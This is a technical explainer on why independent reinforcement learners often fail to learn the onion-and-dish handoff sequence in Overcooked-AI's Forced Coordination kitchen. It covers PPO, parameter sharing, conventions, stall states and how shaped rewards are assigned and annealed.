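# Learning a handoff sequence in Overcooked: why independent learners often fail when a counter separates the cooks

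## The cooking task and the agents that learn it

Overcooked-AI is a small cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of several agents that learn by trial and error in one environment, use it to test cooperation. Both players receive the same points, so they have no conflict of interest, and a pair does badly only because of poor coordination or poor play. In one of the kitchens, Forced Coordination, a counter separates the two cooks, and one cook has to pass ingredients over it before the pair can make soup. Agents that learn separately often never work out how to do this.

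Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They suspected that agents trained only with copies of themselves would cooperate badly with people, and they wanted a task that would show this. They simplified the commercial video game *Overcooked* to include only onions, dishes and soups.

### The rules

The kitchen is a grid of floor tiles, counters, pots, dispensers and a serving point. At every time step, both cooks act simultaneously, each choosing one of six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the tile in front of the cook. For instance, a cook who is holding an onion and facing a counter puts the onion down.

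A soup takes three onions in a pot and 20 time steps of cooking. A cook then has to put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving point, which earns both players 20 points. The steps before delivery earn nothing, though many experimenters add rewards for them. Onions and dishes never run out, so time is the main limit. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents over 400 time steps, so a score of 100 means the agents delivered five soups in that time.

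These settings vary across studies and versions of the game. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) uses episodes of 200 steps instead of 400, so its scores are hard to compare with those from the longer episodes. According to its documentation, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, the maintained version of the code, allows up to three ingredients per soup, while the 2019 game required exactly three onions.

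The five standard kitchens are Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Most of them are difficult because the cooks crowd each other or must choose a strategy. In Forced Coordination, the cooks cannot get in each other's way, but neither can make a soup alone, because the supply cook can reach only the onions and dishes and the pot cook can reach only the pots and the serving point. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents alongside a competent model of a human player, the agents in most kitchens tended to settle into letting the human model collect the reward. This did not happen in Forced Coordination, because both players need some skill before either earns anything. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the kitchen as especially sensitive to roles and handoff conventions.

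Each agent can observe the whole kitchen. In the version that *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses, each agent receives the kitchen as a stack of 26 grids, with separate grids for such things as the cooks' positions, the directions they face, loose objects and the state of the pots. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that the coordination difficulty comes solely from the partner's behaviour. For example, the pot cook can see that the supply cook is holding an onion, but not what the supply cook will do with it.

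### Policies, returns and policy gradients

Formally the game is a two-agent Markov game with a common reward. Such a game consists of

- a set of states $S$, where a state here records the position of each cook, what each is holding, and the contents of every counter and pot;
- a set of actions for each cook, $A_1$ and $A_2$, with six actions in each;
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$, the probability of the next state given the current state and both actions;
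- a reward $R(s, a_1, a_2)$ that goes to both cooks;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the two actions, and not on how the cooks got there.

A cook's policy $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a 20-point soup delivered at step 100 adds about 7.3 to the return from the start of the episode. Published scores are usually undiscounted totals. Each cook tries to maximize its expected return, which depends on both cooks' policies. For example, waiting beside an empty counter makes sense for the pot cook only if an onion is coming.

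In the experiments that matter here the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. A policy-gradient method lets the agent play for a while, then shifts the weights in the direction that should raise the expected return. The usual estimate of that direction is

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big].$$

The term $\hat A_t$ is the advantage, which estimates how much higher the return was after the action than expected from that state. Training makes an action more likely in that state if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The expected return comes from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the return from each state. The first network, the actor, chooses the actions, and the critic is used only during training.

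Training depends on chance, both in the networks' initial weights and in each action the policy samples. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness, and researchers also use the word for the resulting training run. Two seeds of the same algorithm can produce very different results.

Nearly all the work on Forced Coordination uses one policy-gradient method, proximal policy optimisation or PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, started from a practical annoyance. It would be economical to take many gradient steps on each batch of experience, but doing so with the plain method often changes the policy so much that it wrecks it. PPO discourages large changes. For each action in the batch it computes the ratio $r_t(\theta)$ of the action's new probability to its old one, and then maximises

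$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$, and an action that had probability 0.10 turned out better than expected. The objective increases as the probability rises to 0.12, then stays flat for that batch. If an update has lowered the probability instead, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the full penalty applies. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, policies trained with the clipped objective averaged 0.82, while those trained without clipping averaged −0.39.

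Many implementations also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random so that the agent continues to explore. These settings vary considerably between Overcooked experiments. Carroll and colleagues (2019) used $\epsilon = 0.05$ and an entropy weight of 0.1. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) used 0.2 and 0.01. The 2019 settings therefore restricted policy changes more tightly and rewarded exploration more strongly.

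### Four ways to train two cooks

PPO is an algorithm for one agent. To use it with two cooks, the experimenter has to decide how many networks to train and whose experience to train each one on.

Each cook has its own actor and critic networks, updates them only from its own experience, and treats its partner as part of the environment. This is independent learning in the strict sense, and with PPO it is called independent PPO (IPPO). Shcherbinin and colleagues trained their cooks this way. The pot cook's network never receives the supply cook's experience, so when one cook discovers something useful, the other has to discover it too or adapt to the change in its partner's behavior. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) describe two further problems in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* The environment keeps changing because the partner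 keeps learning, which removes the usual guarantees that learning will converge. A learner also cannot always tell a partner's exploration from randomness in the world. If no onion turns up on the counter, the pot cook cannot directly tell whether its partner has stopped passing onions or just took a random step.

With **one shared network**, both cooks act through the same weights, which are updated using both cooks' experience. This is called parameter sharing. When an agent trains by playing with a copy of itself, as Carroll and colleagues' PPO agents did, it is called self-play. The network still needs an input that identifies which cook it is controlling. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the common solution, which is to add the agent's index to its observation. Carroll and colleagues' encoding serves the same purpose by marking the player's own position. A shared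 network can learn to put things down on a counter while controlling the supply cook, then use that skill when controlling the pot cook. Each update also changes both cooks' behaviour at once.

Authors call both of these arrangements "independent", which causes confusion. The IPPO of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, which many people have in mind when they cite the method, shares network parameters across all the agents' actors and across all their critics. Its agents are independent only in that each agent's actor and critic use that agent's own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) classes parameter sharing as centralised information added to independent learners, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise counts network parameters among the things a centralised training phase can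 supply. This classification seems better, since a good result for "IPPO" with shared weights is little evidence of how two cooks who share no weights would perform.

The difference probably matters more in Forced Coordination than in most settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls independent PPO a surprisingly strong baseline, especially when agents share parameters and have symmetric roles, and adds that different roles call for more structure. The two cooks are hard to classify because their jobs have little in common, but they have the same six actions and the same kind of observation. Yu, Velu and colleagues required only those two similarities before they let agents share a network in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2022).

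With a **centralised critic**, each cook still acts on its own observation, but during training the critic receives the observations of all the agents, or the full state. PPO with such a critic is called multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO. A better-informed critic should estimate the advantage more accurately, and it isn't needed after training. The evidence that this helps is mixed, even where agents see only part of the world. On a hard StarCraft map called "corridor", Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' IPPO won a median 80% of its test games, against 0% in the MAPPO results they compared it with. Yu and colleagues later got about 98% or better from both methods, using their own implementations.

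In Overcooked-AI, each cook already observes the whole kitchen, so pooling their observations gives a critic no new information about the state. Yu and colleagues noted that MAPPO and IPPO were the same method in a football simulator where every player's observation described the full state. If MAPPO beats IPPO in a fully observed kitchen, it makes sense to look first for a difference between the two set-ups other than the critic's input, and shared weights are an obvious candidate.

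**A single controller.** One policy chooses both cooks' actions together from 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs and learns from what happens on both sides of the counter. It has no partner to predict, and the two cooks cannot hold mismatched plans. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which is manageable with two, but the policy must still control both cooks after training. Carroll and colleagues used a roughly similar planner that computed a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, observed the partner's actual move and replanned. It scored higher when paired with itself than the PPO agents did when paired with themselves. However, they could run it in only two kitchens, and it left counters out of its high-level choices, so as built it could not have planned to pass an onion across one.

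### What a convention is

Two cooks who have learned to make soup across a counter seem to have settled on a convention. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis defines the term fairly exactly, starting with coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to make them fit. When such a problem recurs, a regularity in how a group behaves is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do.

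His example is the telephone in Oberlin, Ohio, where for about a decade the exchange cut off all local calls after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to ring while the other waited. If both rang or both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back. A rule that the recipient should ring back, or the older of the two, would have worked nearly as well once enough people followed it.

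In this example, one person rings and the other waits, so it resembles the kitchen more closely than driving on the right would. *Convention for One* (2026) calls this complementary coordination, as opposed to coordination in which everyone has to do the same thing, and notes that group conventions often involve actions taken in sequence. Order also matters in Forced Coordination, because the pot cook can't pick up an onion until someone has put it down.

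Not all of Lewis's conditions apply to neural networks. His fuller definition also requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the conditions hold, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A trained policy is roughly a table of tendencies, and there is little reason to think it has beliefs about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports a similar objection about people from Tyler Burge, who argued that they can follow a convention without realising that any alternative exists, as an isolated society might if it believed its own language was the only possible one. For agents like these cooks, it is enough to require a sequential convention, an order of dependent actions that each agent follows because the other does. Even when a pair delivers soup repeatedly, it may not be obvious that either cook's behaviour depends on the other's in this way.

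The supply cook puts three onions and a dish on the counter, one after another. The pot cook picks up each onion and loads it into the pot, waits for the soup to cook, fills the dish and delivers it. This sequence is easy to work out from the rules and to script, but when Shcherbinin and colleagues trained pairs of cooks in this kitchen, with 25 seeds for each of five learners, most runs of every learner finished with a score of zero.

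## What the two cooks must agree on

The grid below shows the whole Forced Coordination kitchen. It follows Schröder's conversion of the original layout files in *Merge branch '142-restructure-reinforcement-learning-files-2' into 'dev'*, a code change to a similar cooking simulator, but uses more readable symbols.

```
#  #  #  P  #
O  .  =  B  P
O  .  =  .  #
D  A  =  .  #
#  #  #  S  #
```

A is the supply cook and B is the pot cook, each on its starting tile. O is an onion dispenser, D the dish dispenser, P a pot and S the serving point. Dots are floor, the three = cells are the shared counter, and # is any other counter. Each cook has a strip of three floor tiles and can reach only the cells next to the tile it stands on.

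| Floor tile | Supply cook can reach | Pot cook can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Top | onions, top shared cell, a spare counter | both pots, top shared cell |
| Middle | onions, middle shared cell | middle shared cell, a spare counter |
| Bottom | dishes, bottom shared cell, a spare counter | serving point, bottom shared cell, a spare counter |

A cook that tries to walk into a counter turns to face it instead of moving, so passing an onion takes no walking if both cooks stand on their top tiles. The supply cook presses left, interact, right, interact. The pot cook then presses left, interact, up, interact to put the onion in the pot. The dish dispenser is at the bottom and the pots are at the top, so someone has to carry each dish two tiles up, and either cook can do it.

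### One soup, interaction by interaction

The cooks can't hand objects to each other directly. Everything that crosses has to go on the shared counter, and each cell holds one object. A soup therefore takes four handoffs, three for onions and one for a dish:

1. The supply cook takes an onion from a dispenser and puts it on the shared counter (2 interactions).
2. The pot cook picks up the onion and puts it in a pot (2).
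3. The cooks do the same with two more onions (8).
4. The supply cook takes a dish and puts it on the shared counter (2).
5. The pot cook picks up the dish, fills it with the finished soup and delivers it (3).

That makes 17 "interact" actions, 8 by the supply cook and 9 by the pot cook, plus all the turning and walking in between.

Some versions of the software need one more interaction, to start the soup cooking. In the 2019 game, the soup starts cooking on its own once the third onion is in the pot. HumanCompatibleAI's *Instructions* for the online demo give the same rule, and *LLM-Coordination* (2023), which tests language models in these kitchens, uses it too. So does CoGrid's *Overcooked*, a reimplementation, although its soups take 30 steps instead of 20. But the online tutorial *Overcooked* reports, from a test of the December 2023 code, that the timer starts only when a cook interacts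 with the filled pot, which brings the total to 18.

This adds one time step per soup for a scripted pair, since the pot cook is already facing the pot with empty hands, but a learner has to discover another unrewarded action. The package contains test layouts with "old_dynamics" in their names, so it can probably still run the earlier rule. The easy way to check is to put three onions in a pot, do nothing for 20 steps and see whether there is soup.

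Several orders work besides the one above. Each object has to go from dispenser to counter to the pot cook's hands. Cooking can't start without the third onion, and delivery requires a filled dish. The dish doesn't depend on the onions until the pot cook needs it, so the supply cook can pass it before, between or after the onions.

Competent cooks can overlap much of this work. The supply cook fetches the next onion while the pot cook loads the last one, and passes the dish while the soup cooks. With automatic cooking and no wasted moves, the third onion can be in the pot by about step 17, and the first delivery comes at about step 40.

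After that, the pot cook is the bottleneck. Based on a count of moves on the grid, it needs at least 20 time steps per soup (nine interactions and eleven moves or turns), compared with 18 for the supply cook. To get near one soup every 20 steps, the pair has to use both pots, loading one while the other cooks. A pair that uses one pot, and refills it only after delivering, needs about 36 steps per soup. Over 400 steps, a pair using both pots can deliver at most 20 soups, for 400 points, while a pair using one pot this way can deliver at most 11, for 220 points.

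A pair can be far slower than this and still have learned the sequence. When Carroll and colleagues collected games between human players, they discarded Forced Coordination games that scored below 160 in roughly 1,200 steps. A score of 160 is eight soups, or one every 150 steps.

### What the layout fixes and what stays free

The layout fixes each cook's role for the whole episode. The cook who starts on the left supplies, and the one who starts on the right cooks. Carroll and colleagues also tested their agents with the starting positions switched, which requires a policy that can do both jobs. Two independent learners that always start on the same sides need to learn only one job each.

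The direction of the handoffs is fixed too, since nothing useful can go from right to left. What remains free is mostly detail:

- **When to pass the dish.** An early dish takes up a third of the shared counter until the pot cook needs it. A late one leaves finished soup sitting in the pot.
- **Which cell to use.** The top cell is best for the pot cook, because it is next to the pots. For dishes, the bottom cell is best for the supply cook.
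- **One pot or two.** Two is faster, but a pot cook that alternates between them puts four onions in before either pot has three.
- **When to wait.** The pot cook can stand at the counter until something arrives, or go and do something else.

The dish can take any of four places in the order, and each of the four objects can go on any of three cells, so there are at most 4 × 3⁴ = 324 ways to pass the objects for one soup. A cook that can see the whole kitchen often doesn't need to agree on one of these in advance, because it can watch what its partner does.

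Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, worked out how to separate what a cook must know about its partner from what it can ignore. They treat two partner policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ as equivalent if exactly the same replies are best against both:

$$\pi \sim \pi' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathrm{BR}(\pi) = \mathrm{BR}(\pi').$$

Here $\mathrm{BR}(\pi)$ is the set of policies that earn the highest return when paired with $\pi$. The resulting classes correspond to conventions. If there are several classes, a cook needs to know which one its partner belongs to. If there is only one, the cooks need no prior agreement.

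The researchers computed these classes for small Overcooked problems lasting 7 to 11 steps. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks must get past each other and choose ingredients and a pot, the researchers expected several classes but found one, because each cook could watch the other and respond. In a second kitchen, an onion had to go into the pot exactly one step after a tomato. This produced two classes, which differed in who fetched which vegetable. When the researchers made the pot block the cooks' view of each other, the two classes became six, because the cooks now also had to agree on the timing in advance. They concluded that prior knowledge matters in Overcooked only when the cooks must choose simultaneously between equally good but incompatible plans.

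By that reasoning, the cooks need to settle very little beforehand in Forced Coordination. If the supply cook puts an onion on the middle cell instead of the top one, the pot cook can see it there and walk one tile. Still, *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) points out that agents who move simultaneously may pick different Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of policies that neither agent can improve on alone. But here, a wrong guess about the cell usually delays the soup by a few steps rather than preventing it.

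Lauffer and colleagues' argument applies to cooks who respond perfectly to whatever they see, but a trained network has only learned to respond to what its partner did in training. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents always used the top pot. When a human filled the bottom one instead, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top pot, even though it could see the bottom one. So a trained pair may become fixed on a choice that ideal cooks could leave open.

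### How a pair gets stuck

Some mistakes waste more than a few steps. Each cook can hold only one object, the kitchen has no bin, and the serving point accepts only soup, so a cook holding the wrong object has to find somewhere to put it.

| Stalled state | Why it lasts | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Three dishes fill the shared counter before the pots have enough onions | No onion can cross | Either cook moves a dish to a spare counter |
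| The pot cook holds an onion and both pots are full | It can't pick up a dish, and the pots won't empty without one | The pot cook puts the onion on a free counter |
| The pot cook holds a dish and no pot has three onions | Only the pot cook can load the pots, and its hands are full | The pot cook puts the dish down |
| Three onions fill the shared counter, both pots are full and the pot cook has no dish | No dish can cross | Either cook moves an onion to a spare counter |
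| A pot has three onions but this version needs a manual start | Nobody has started it | The pot cook interacts with the pot, empty-handed |

Waiting doesn't help in any of these cases, but they are hard to tell apart from ordinary play, where a pot cook with empty hands and an empty counter should wait. Getting out often means undoing something useful. A pot cook that puts down an onion is further from loading it, and benefits only after it has fetched a dish and delivered a soup.

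Each cook has two spare counters, which together with the three shared ones make seven usable counter cells. Nine dishes, one on each cell and one in each cook's hands, would leave both cooks stuck until the episode ended, even in an otherwise empty kitchen, because the original game's dispensers don't take items back. Schröder's simulator has a setting that lets a cook undo a pickup, which would allow the pair to escape.

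Random actions can break a stall by chance. Carroll and colleagues trained models to imitate human players, but these models sometimes repeated one action forever. The researchers therefore made them act randomly after three steps in the same position. A PPO policy samples its actions, so it has some of this randomness early in training but loses it as its choices become nearly certain.

### Is the sequence a convention?

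A convention in Lewis's sense needs a workable alternative, and most of the free choices in this kitchen have one. A pair that always uses the top cell could have used the middle one. If each cook has adapted to the other's habit, neither gains by switching alone.

In the basic sequence, onions and a dish must go from left to right because no other arrangement produces soup. The cooks can't swap roles, even if the pot cook would rather supply, whereas either of Lewis's telephone callers could have rung back.

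The other stable outcome is to produce nothing. If the supply cook never passes anything, the pot cook scores zero whatever it does, so any policy is a best response, including one that ignores the counter. The same holds with the roles reversed, so two cooks who both ignore the counter are in a Nash equilibrium. This is hardly a rival convention, because each cook is indifferent between keeping to it and deviating alone, and both would be better off making soup.

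This suggests that most failures occur because the cooks don't discover the handoff together. Oberlin's residents already knew how to ring and how to wait, and only had to settle who did which. In Overcooked, the counter settles the roles, but independent learners still have to discover that those roles are worth performing. Putting an onion on the counter leads to reward only if the pot cook has learned what to do with it, and the pot cook has no reason to learn that until onions arrive.

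The case for mismatched choices is weaker, but they could still explain some failures. Suppose a supply cook has learned to pass dishes first and a pot cook has learned to pick up whatever appears. Each habit could work with a different partner, but together they leave the pot cook holding a dish beside an empty pot. Learners could plausibly go through such a phase and stop attempting handoffs before they received any reward. Pairs that have never discovered the sequence should make few handoffs, while mismatched pairs should pass many objects but deliver no soup. Both kinds of pairs score zero, so an experimenter who logs only the score can't distinguish them.

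### Other divided kitchens

Kitchens with counters down the middle vary widely in how much cooperation they require. In Counter Circuit, one of the five standard layouts, passing onions over the counter is a shortcut. A cook who never learns this can carry the onions around and still make soup, so a pair can learn to cook first and to cooperate later. In Forced Coordination, a pair can't learn to make soup before learning to cooperate.

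*ZSC-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for agents that must work with unfamiliar partners, includes two kitchens that relax the division. In Bothway Coordination, cooks on both sides can reach onions and pots, which cuts the long waits of Forced Coordination and allows more kinds of cooperation. The other is a Forced Coordination kitchen with tomatoes on the shared counter, where both cooks can reach them. *CooT* (2025) lists five recipes for kitchens with both ingredients, and the smallest mixed recipe is one onion and one tomato. With that recipe, the supply cook would have to pass only an onion and a dish, two handoffs instead of four. The cooks would also have to agree on which soup they are making. If one is making onion soup and the other adds a tomato, they may notice the conflict too late, even if they watch each other.

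*Collab-Overcooked* (2025) keeps the strict division for language-model agents, who share only the counter, and gives them more utensils and ingredients. *LLM-Coordination* tells each model in text which side it is on and what it can reach. The model therefore starts with the division of labour that independent learners have to find by trial and error, so its success is poor evidence about learning from scratch.

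*Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (Jiang, Ding and Lu, 2024) provides the closest comparison for independent learners. It trained cooks with no shared parameters in a two-room tomato kitchen. The left cook can reach the tomatoes and the serving point, and the right cook can reach the dishes and the pot, so a tomato has to cross from left to right and the finished soup has to come back. Each cook needs something from the other, whereas in Forced Coordination the supply cook never receives anything.

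In other ways their task is much easier. A soup takes one tomato and no cooking time, and the episode ends with the first delivery. Counting a separate action to start the pot, the job takes about ten interactions and two handoffs:

| | Forced Coordination | Jiang and colleagues' kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that cross | three onions and a dish, all one way | a tomato one way, the soup back |
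| Handoffs per soup | 4 | 2 |
| Interactions per soup | 17 or 18 | about 10 |
| Cooking time | 20 steps | none |
| Episode | fixed length, many soups | ends at the first soup |

Jiang and colleagues built three versions. In Base and Narrow, each cook sees only its own room and the middle counter. In Narrow, objects can cross only at the middle of that counter, so a tomato left there can block the soup on its way back. The restricted view also makes prior agreement more important, because the left cook can't see whether its partner has a dish ready. Lauffer and colleagues found the same problem when they hid their cooks from each other. The third version, Large, is a bigger kitchen. There the researchers removed the restriction on the cooks' view because preliminary runs had shown that the task was hard to learn with it.

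## Choosing the reward and who receives it

The game's own scoring is a sparse reward because it gives points only for deliveries. Before the first delivery, every return is zero, so the critic learns to predict zero and PPO's advantages shrink to zero. Only the entropy bonus still changes the policy, and it pushes the policy towards random play. Many experimenters therefore add a shaped reward, which gives extra points for intermediate steps. They have to choose which steps earn points, which cook receives them, and when to stop giving them.

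### The account for one soup

The usual scheme gives 3 points for putting an onion in a pot, 3 for taking a dish when one is needed, and 5 for picking up a finished soup. Only the cook that performs the step gets the points. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), a study of rewards written by a language model, reports these values. They are the built-in shaping rewards in the fast version of Overcooked from *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), which runs on graphics processors.

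| Step | Supply cook | Pot cook |
|---|---|---|
| Take three onions from a dispenser | 0 | |
| Put them on the shared counter | 0 | |
| Pick them up from the counter | | 0 |
| Put them in a pot | | 9 |
| Take a dish from the dispenser | 3 | |
| Put it on the shared counter | 0 | |
| Pick it up from the counter | | 0 |
| Fill it with soup | | 5 |
| **Shaped points for one soup** | **3** | **14** |
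| Deliver the soup | 20 | 20 |

The supply cook performs 8 of the 17 interactions and receives 3 of the 17 shaped points, all of them for one dish. Neither cook receives any reward for a handoff. The first reward for an onion goes to the pot cook when it loads one, which it can't do until the supply cook has put one on the counter, so the later rewards depend on that first handoff.

This scheme makes more sense in a kitchen like Cramped Room, where either cook can do every job. A cook that makes a soup alone collects all 17 points, and each reward comes soon after the action that earned it. In Forced Coordination, the counter limits which jobs each cook can do, so the same points are split very unevenly between them.

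### Paying one cook or both

The alternative is to give both cooks the points whenever either one performs a rewarded step. CoGrid's *Overcooked* does this, giving 3 points for an onion in a pot, 5 for a soup pickup and nothing for a dish. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test of models that take in images and text, also does this and gives 2 points for each rewarded step.

Suppose the supply cook puts an onion on the top shared cell and the pot cook loads it about four steps later. If both cooks receive the 3 points for loading, those points are worth about 2.9 to the supply cook when it puts the onion down, with a discount factor of 0.99. If only the pot cook receives them, the supply cook gets nothing for that onion until it can earn the dish reward or the pair delivers. On the fastest schedule, delivery comes about 36 steps after the first onion reaches the counter, so the 20 points for delivery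 are worth about 14 at that moment, which is more than enough incentive once deliveries happen.

The table compares the three rewards using the standard 3, 3 and 5.

| | Sparse | Shaped, acting cook only | Shaped, both cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply cook's points before delivery | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Pot cook's points before delivery | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| Interactions up to the supply cook's first payment | 17 | 5 or 13, depending on the dish rule | 4 |
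| Do both cooks have the same reward? | yes | no | yes |

Some versions reward a dish as soon as a pot holds one onion, while others do so only once a soup is cooking. Under the stricter rule, the cooks have to pass and load all three onions before the supply cook can receive any reward.

Rewarding only the acting cook also changes the game, because the cooks no longer share a reward during training and can have different incentives. The pot cook earns 3 points for every onion until both pots are full, while the supply cook earns nothing for onions and 3 points for a dish.

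Rewarding both cooks also has a drawback, because each gets credit for whatever it happened to be doing while its partner worked. If the supply cook is walking up and down when the pot cook loads an onion, the walking gets some of the credit. These errors average out over many episodes, but they make the advantage estimates noisier.

Rewarding both cooks seems the better default for two independent learners in Forced Coordination, because it gives the supply cook the earliest sign that passing an onion was useful. Even then, neither cook gets points unless the pot cook picks up the onion and puts it in the pot. The experiments below don't show whether this default is better, because none of them compares giving the same points to one cook with giving them to both.

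Parameter sharing probably reduces the problem without removing it. The shared network learns from the pot cook's rewards as well as the supply cook's, but training still credits the supply cook's actions only with the supply cook's own rewards.

### Check what the code pays for

Papers describe the rewarded steps differently, even when they use the same software. Urgun and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* both take their shaping rewards from JaxMARL, but the latter mentions no condition on picking up a plate.

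| Work | Onion in pot | Taking a dish | Picking up soup | When a dish pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | while a soup is cooking |
| Urgun | 3 | 3 | 5 | when one is needed |
| *State Blocking* | 3 | 3 | 5 | no condition given |
| *VS-Bench* | 2 | 2 | 2 | when a pot holds onions or is cooking |
| CoGrid's *Overcooked* | 3 | 0 | 5 | never |

Other researchers chose different steps to reward. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), the only shaping reward is 1 point for each tomato put in a pot. If only the acting cook receives that point, the supply cook in a divided kitchen earns nothing before delivery. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) lists many more events that could be rewarded, including putting an onion or a dish on a counter and picking it up again, so an experimenter could reward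 the handoff directly.

Rewarding every dish taken from the dispenser would be a serious flaw. If each one earned 3 points, the supply cook could collect 18 points without any help by placing five dishes on the counter cells it can reach and holding a sixth. Its part in a soup earns only 3 shaped points. The dishes would also block the shared counter, which makes up three of those five cells. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* guards against this by counting a dish pickup as useful only when no dishes are on the counter, among other conditions.

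Rutherford and colleagues describe their game as mimicking the original, so JaxMARL probably has some condition. It is still worth reading the reward function in the installed version and then testing it with scripted cooks. Make one soup and log each cook's shaped points at every step. If the totals are 14 and 3, the account above holds. Then try the awkward cases:

- The supply cook takes a dish while both pots are empty.
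- It takes a dish when a pot holds one onion, and again when a soup is cooking.
- It takes a second dish while the first is still on the counter.
- The pot cook picks up a dish from the counter instead of the dispenser.

The last case matters because "picking up a dish" could cover both. If the pot cook earned 3 points for it, its total would rise to 17.

It also helps to check whether published scores include the shaped points, as those in *VS-Bench* do. A delivered soup there earns 20 points in total, 10 for delivery and 10 for the steps before it, so a pair can score without delivering anything.

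### Annealing the shaped reward

Most experimenters want agents that deliver soup, and judge them on deliveries alone. *CooT* points out that the shaped points are not available when the agents are tested, and that this mismatch can hurt performance. The common solution is annealing, which means reducing the shaped reward to zero during training. With a linear schedule that ends at training step $N$, cook $i$ receives

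$$r_i^{\text{train}} = r^{\text{task}} + \max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{n}{N}\right) r_i^{\text{shaped}}$$

at training step $n$. Halfway through the schedule, an onion in a pot is worth 1.5 points instead of 3.

Carroll and colleagues set $N$ to 2.5 million steps (6,250 episodes) for their self-play agents in Forced Coordination. They also trained small populations of agents that played with each other, and for these they set $N$ to 7 million of the 8 million training steps in this kitchen, the longest schedule of the five kitchens. The population-based agents in *CooT* had a schedule of 10 million steps, the full length of their training.

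The main danger is that the shaped reward reaches zero before the pair delivers its first soup. Suppose the pot cook has learned to load onions, but neither cook has learned what to do with the dish. Loading an onion then earns nothing, and the only reward left is the sparse one for delivering soup, which the pair has never received. The critic's value estimates fall toward zero, and the entropy bonus gradually makes the pot cook's actions more random, so it loads onions less reliably. The pair may end up further from delivering a soup than it was in the middle of training.

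Seeds reach their first delivery at different times, so a schedule that suits the average seed can phase out the shaped reward before slower seeds have delivered a soup. One precaution is to record when each seed first delivers and extend the schedule well past the slowest successful seed. Another is to wait until the pair has delivered a set number of soups before reducing the shaped reward. A pair that never delivers would then keep its shaped reward until training ended, which does no harm because the run would have scored zero anyway.

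Leaving the shaped reward on throughout training is less risky than it sounds, provided the conditions for giving it are sound. Every soup requires the same rewarded steps, so constant shaping mostly raises the value of a soup, to 34 points for the pot cook and 23 for the supply cook. With no dish available, the pot cook can earn at most 18 points, by filling both pots, and then has to wait for a dish. Urgun used constant shaping and scored the agents on deliveries alone.

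### Potential-based shaping

Some shaped rewards can stay on without changing which policies are best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to build them. The experimenter chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives every state a number, such as a rough measure of how far along the soup is. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then pays

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

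Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly all the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the experimenter sets the final state's potential to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the cooks cannot affect the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best.

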